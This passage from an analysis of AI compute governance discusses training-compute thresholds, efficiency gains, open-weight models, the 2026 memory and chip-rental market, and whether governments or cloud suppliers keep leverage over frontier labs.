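A fixed threshold soon becomes too high to catch dangerous models and too low to single out the few companies at the frontier. If legislators chose 10^26 because models of that size could do something dangerous, and the compute needed for the same ability falls 3× a year, they would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years to keep catching that ability. If they chose it to single out the frontier companies, they would have to raise it to around 10^28 to avoid covering many ordinary developers.

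*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which makes sense for a rule aimed at the frontier. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can change it by delegated act, without a full vote in Parliament. That is quick by legislative standards, but officials still have to decide which purpose the threshold should serve.

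Barnett wants the option of banning dangerous training runs altogether, so his threshold would have to keep falling. Proposed ceilings for international agreements range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the strictest ceiling after about four years if the compute required falls 3× a year, two and a half years at 6×, or a year and a half at 20×.

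Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research into efficiency. These would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would have to interview researchers to find out what they were working on, and researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate.

Developers can also get more from a small model by running it for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU Act nor President Biden's revoked order attaches any duty to inference. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model made many attempts at each answer. Such a model would fall below the threshold, but all those attempts would still require chips, so a cloud company supplying them could still cut the developer off.

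### Four months behind

Somebody who only wants a recent capability can use an open-weight model instead of training one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. According to Barnett, the weights of a leading open model take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

This nearly destroys the first kind of leverage in some cases. If the US withheld chips from Larch to keep a capability out of the world, and another developer planned to publish a similar model, the government might gain only a few months before that model's weights were released, after which nobody could recall them.

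An open model does much less for Larch itself. Larch could download one after losing its chips, but it couldn't charge much for something its customers can download too. It would also need thousands of chips to serve those customers at scale.

The four-month gap may understate how far open models lag, because developers can train for the tests that such comparisons use. The gap could also widen. Developers of open models need a lot of compute, and many are Chinese labs that depend on chips they rent abroad. If the November 2026 rule on such rentals works, those labs may have trouble keeping pace.

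### Signs of a lasting shortage

Memory is the clearest case of continuing scarcity. In October 2026 Samsung said it had sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory. It expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Part of the cause is that the next generations use larger chips with more metal layers, so a factory gets fewer chips from each wafer.

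SK Hynix, whose quarterly revenue had just reached a record $78.3 billion, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't start until that year (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Engadget, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*).

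All three companies profit when buyers panic, so their forecasts need some support from elsewhere, and contracts provide it. Samsung has long-term agreements with ten large customers covering 60 to 70 percent of its capacity, and SK Hynix has sold more than half of its planned output for 2027 and 2028 the same way. Han (2026) found in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that manufacturers had finished most of their negotiations for the following year by August. Customers wouldn't commit so early if they expected memory to be cheap later.

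Memory makers are converting ordinary production lines to high-bandwidth memory. A Samsung executive expected high-bandwidth memory to take up nearly 30 percent of the industry's DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 percent in 2026. But AI data centres already consume about 70 percent of all DRAM, so there is less and less left to divert from phones and laptops.

More memory wouldn't help a lab whose data centre has no electricity, and new American data centres still take about two years to open. Chips stayed scarce in 2026 even though the largest US technology companies were expected to spend some $670 billion, which suggests that money has not been the limit so far.

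Rents for chips have risen as a result. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the price tracker Ornn, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that show H200 rents rising 160 percent and H100 rents 35 percent between January and October. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143 and 54 percent from the same source, perhaps because it compared rents with what normal depreciation would predict. Both report that rents for older chips rose when they should have fallen.

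The rise is recent, however. H100 rents fell by about 23 percent in the first quarter before they recovered. In mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, below the median advertised rate of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). By late November the much faster B300 cost $10.85 an hour, down 5.7 percent in a week (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

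Inference seems to be driving demand for chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the price of AI tokens, the word fragments that labs charge for, had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. She said this had increased use so much that customers were paying up to twice the original price to renew long leases on older chips (IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*). If the whole price cut came from efficiency, each token would take about 40 percent as much compute as before, and demand for chips would grow only if people used more than about 2.5 times as many tokens. The rising rents suggest that they did. Nvidia has an interest in promoting this explanation, but the rents are hard to explain otherwise.

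Using a given capability is getting cheaper even as chips get more expensive, and even a severe shortage does little to slow the spread of old capabilities. At $2.74 an hour, the 48,000 chips in the table would cost about $95 million for 30 days. After three years of progress at 3× per year, the same capability would take 1,800 chips and cost $3.6 million. If rents doubled, it would cost $7.1 million, but less than eight more months of progress would cancel the increase.

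### How a glut could come

The memory chip industry has always gone through booms and busts. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix both lost money in 2023. By late 2026 Samsung's operating profit was up 783 percent in a year, and profits like that give every maker a reason to build more factories. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of overcapacity once the new factories open. These take years to build, so any surplus from them would probably arrive near the end of the decade.

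A financial crisis could end the scarcity much sooner. Many smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, borrow heavily to buy chips and repay the loans by renting out the chips. In October 2026 their shares fell sharply after borrowing costs jumped at CoreWeave, one of the largest. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of its competitor Nebius, replied that demand still far exceeded supply and that he expected to sell all the capacity due to open in 2027 (고, in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*). He was defending his own company's shares, though chip rents supported his claim.

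Both sides could be right, because a current shortage doesn't guarantee that customers will be able to pay later. Much of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, for example, depends on revenue it hasn't earned yet.

Demand growth wouldn't have to slow dramatically to leave chips idle. If chip makers kept doubling the world's compute every seven months, the total would rise from about 66 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 217 million a year later. If demand only doubled in that time, nearly 40 percent of the compute would go unused. The memory shortage makes such fast growth in supply unlikely, which offers some protection against a glut.

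If chips sat idle, cloud companies would lose leverage first, because labs could easily switch providers. A collapse in financing would also make it harder to keep a lab from the frontier, because that depends on its rivals adding compute. If their budgets stopped growing, Larch could keep up with them using the chips it already had.

The effect on ownership is less certain. Hyperscalers with plenty of cash might buy failed neoclouds' data centres cheaply, which would leave even more of the world's compute with a few American companies. Or the chips might go to hundreds of smaller buyers.

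### Does leverage need scarcity?

Control over access can provide leverage even when the resource isn't scarce. SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks in 2012 even though payment messages were not in short supply. Similarly, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had enough chips but lacked a licence that only one office could issue.

Concentrated ownership could let chips serve as leverage even in a glut. Five US companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China had about another 10 percent and SpaceXAI had 3 percent, which left about 16 percent for everyone else. If a fifth of that remainder were idle, it would be 3.2 percent of the world's compute, while Anthropic was using about 6 percent. If the US government ordered every American cloud company to drop Anthropic, the lab could replace only about half of what it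 had lost, and only by renting every one of those idle chips from owners in many countries.

Those owners would also have to risk angering the US government. A surplus would make them somewhat more willing to take that risk, because a company with idle chips can wait a long time for its next delivery from Nvidia.

A government can also create a shortage for one group while everyone else is well supplied. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 internationally reportedly cost 18.5 million yuan in China in October, more than four and a half times as much. The higher price shows how much the export controls restrict supply, though some racks were evidently still reaching buyers in China.

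When many sellers offer scarce chips, by contrast, none of them has much power over buyers. The H100 rents advertised in October came from 34 providers. If one refused to serve a small start-up because it disliked the start-up's safety policy, the start-up could rent from another for slightly more. High rents would hurt the start-up, but they would hurt its competitors equally, and no provider could lower them in return for a change in the start-up's behaviour. A frontier lab's position differs only because none of these providers has the hundreds of thousands of chips it needs.

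Suppliers' leverage therefore depends on scarcity more than governments' leverage does. Even if there is a surplus of compute, Washington will keep its power over the large companies that rent it out, unless ownership spreads to companies outside its control.

A long surplus could disperse chips if failed cloud companies sold theirs to small buyers around the world. Barnett expects governments to find it much easier to watch the few factories that make new chips than to trace chips already sold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the owner of 220 second-hand chips could three years from now train a model that takes 48,000 chips today, though that owner still could not compete with a frontier lab.
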